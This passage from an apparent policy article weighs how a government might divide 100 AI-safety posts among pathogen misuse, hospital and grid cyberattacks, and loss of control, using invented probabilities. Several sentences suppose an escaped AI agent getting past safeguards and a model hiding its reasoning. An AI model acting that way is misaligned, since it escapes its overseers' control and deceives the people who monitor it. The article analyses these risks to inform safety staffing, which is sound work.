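At most seven of the countries, fewer than 30%, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment also found clear gaps in emergency response, learning from past incidents, and exercises with other countries. The countries did relatively well on institutions, which means many governments have created an office without giving it reliable information or a rehearsed plan.

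The scores do not measure staff, so a country with a published reporting scheme and five people to read the reports could score higher than one with 50 analysts and no scheme. The assessment also excludes military uses of AI, and its organizers say nobody should treat it as a ranking. It is useful for finding things to fix, but it does not reliably show which country could handle an emergency.

### An example with 100 posts

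Suppose a government has 100 posts to fill. All the numbers here, including the probabilities, are invented only to show how the choice of framing changes the result.

The government sets aside 40 posts as a shared core: 14 engineers who test models and read logs, ten crisis planners and duty officers, eight intelligence analysts and eight lawyers. It divides the other 60 among three scenarios by the formula

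posts for a scenario = 60 × (w × p) / (sum of w × p over all three)

where p is the chance of the scenario in the next ten years and w is the weight the government gives it. This is the best division if each doubling of a team removes the same share of its scenario's risk.

Under harm-threshold framing with a threshold of 50 deaths, all three scenarios have a weight of 1. The government then repeats the calculation with a weight of 10 on extinction.

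| | Chance in ten years | Deaths | Posts with equal weights | Posts with extra weight on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen made with a chatbot's help | 0.4% | 10,000 | 20 | 8 |
| Cyberattack on hospitals and power | 0.6% | 200 | 30 | 12 |
| Escaped AI system that causes extinction | 0.2% | 8 billion | 10 | 40 |
| Shared core | | | 40 | 40 |

Thirty posts move to loss of control, 12 from biosecurity and 18 from cyber defence. The other 70 stay where they are: the shared core, eight in biosecurity, 12 in cyber defence and the ten already in loss of control. A weight of 25 would move ten more posts. No weight could move more than 50, because biosecurity and cyber defence had only 50 specialists between them at the start.

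Weighting by expected deaths would produce a far more extreme split. The pathogen would account for 40 expected deaths, the cyberattack for about one and extinction for 16 million, so all 60 specialist posts would go to loss of control.

The result is as sensitive to the probability as to the weight. If the chance of extinction were 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the tenfold weight would only offset the lower probability, and the government would be back to 20, 30 and 10. Two officials could therefore give human survival the same weight and want very different teams, or give it different weights and want the same team.

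Moving posts is also harder in practice than on paper, because not all staff can retrain easily. Some of the 18 cyber defenders could learn to build secure test environments, since much of containment is ordinary computer security. The 12 biologists could not easily become deception researchers, so the government would have to let them go and hire from the group it finds hardest to recruit.

Money is the smaller obstacle. AISI's budget is roughly £300,000 a year per member of staff, including computing and grants, so 30 posts would cost about £9 million a year. By comparison, Britain has just allocated £165 million to biosecurity.

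### The argument over priorities

People who give priority to preventing irreversible outcomes would choose something like the last column of the table, because extinction would leave no chance to try again. They can also argue that research on deception takes years, so a government cannot wait for proof before hiring. AISI has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

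This position is weakest in assuming that more staff would reduce the risk. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, 40 government researchers may not find out either. AISI's researchers also do not receive information about how the leading models are trained, so extra specialists in loss of control might have little more than finished models to study. A government that moves the posts should therefore demand better access at the same time.

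Others would put the best-documented harms first. The World Internet Conference considers misuse, false information and threats to critical systems the most pressing because they already cause damage, while what could trigger an existential catastrophe remains poorly understood. The same Straits Times article reports evidence that AI helped someone attack Britain's work and pensions ministry in November. Officials can see whether spending on such problems works, and better disease surveillance would save lives even if terrorists never used chatbots.

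But good evidence of a danger doesn't prove that the next pound should be spent on it. Hospitals, police and public health agencies already work on many of these harms, so one more biologist may add less than the first containment engineer would. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives some support to this view, but too little to settle the matter. The conference also calls for tests before deployment, capability thresholds and a way to shut systems down where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, so it isn't proposing simply to wait.

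Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a third view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will determine how fast its effects occur. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence and urge governments to reform their institutions.

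In the 100-post example, someone with this view might move posts from both groups of specialists to hospitals, electricity companies and local emergency services. Backup power is useful whether a criminal, a foreign state or an escaped AI agent caused the blackout, so officials would not need to agree on the probability of extinction first.

Resilience is a limited guide to staffing because it works best when people can absorb the damage and recover. Those who frame AI risk in terms of extinction argue that recovery might not be possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. Anyone who does expect superintelligence will want more people working on prevention.

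### Whether shared staff settle the argument

There is good evidence that most of the useful posts are the same either way, so the dispute may hardly matter in practice. Coordination ranked near the top under most of the decision rules in the pilot study. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also combined some of the work. Its advert *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* is for one manager to cover both subjects.

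Measuring how far AI has automated AI research would also serve both aims, so one team could do this monitoring for both. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, explains that such automation could bring forward the skills needed for cyber and biological attacks and in principle lead to recursive self-improvement.

So the official is right about where to start. A government that has no duty officer, lead agency or engineers who can read an AI agent's logs should put those in place first, whatever its view of extinction risk. In the example, the shared core would take 40 posts, and a small country might never be able to staff much more than that.

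The dispute continues after the core is in place. Thirty of the 100 posts depended on the weight given to extinction, and even the shared posts are not entirely neutral between the two aims. An engineer who spends a week attacking a chatbot's biological safeguards cannot spend that week checking whether a model hides its reasoning. If two new models arrive in one month, somebody has to choose which tests to drop. AISI faced a similar problem when it ran out of time to finish its tests of Astra.

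Secrecy also makes sharing harder. The Star reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. That is sensible for a method of getting anthrax instructions out of a chatbot, but it may prevent a loss-of-control researcher without clearance from seeing the results, even if an escaped agent could use the same method to get past safeguards.

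The new biosecurity lab could add another barrier because it will be an independent nonprofit, while AISI is part of a government department. The two will need an agreement on who may see which information. A government that wants its specialists to help with both kinds of emergency could clear some machine-learning researchers for biological work and give the rest summaries without the dangerous details. Because of the residence rules, it would have to choose which researchers to clear years before it needed them.
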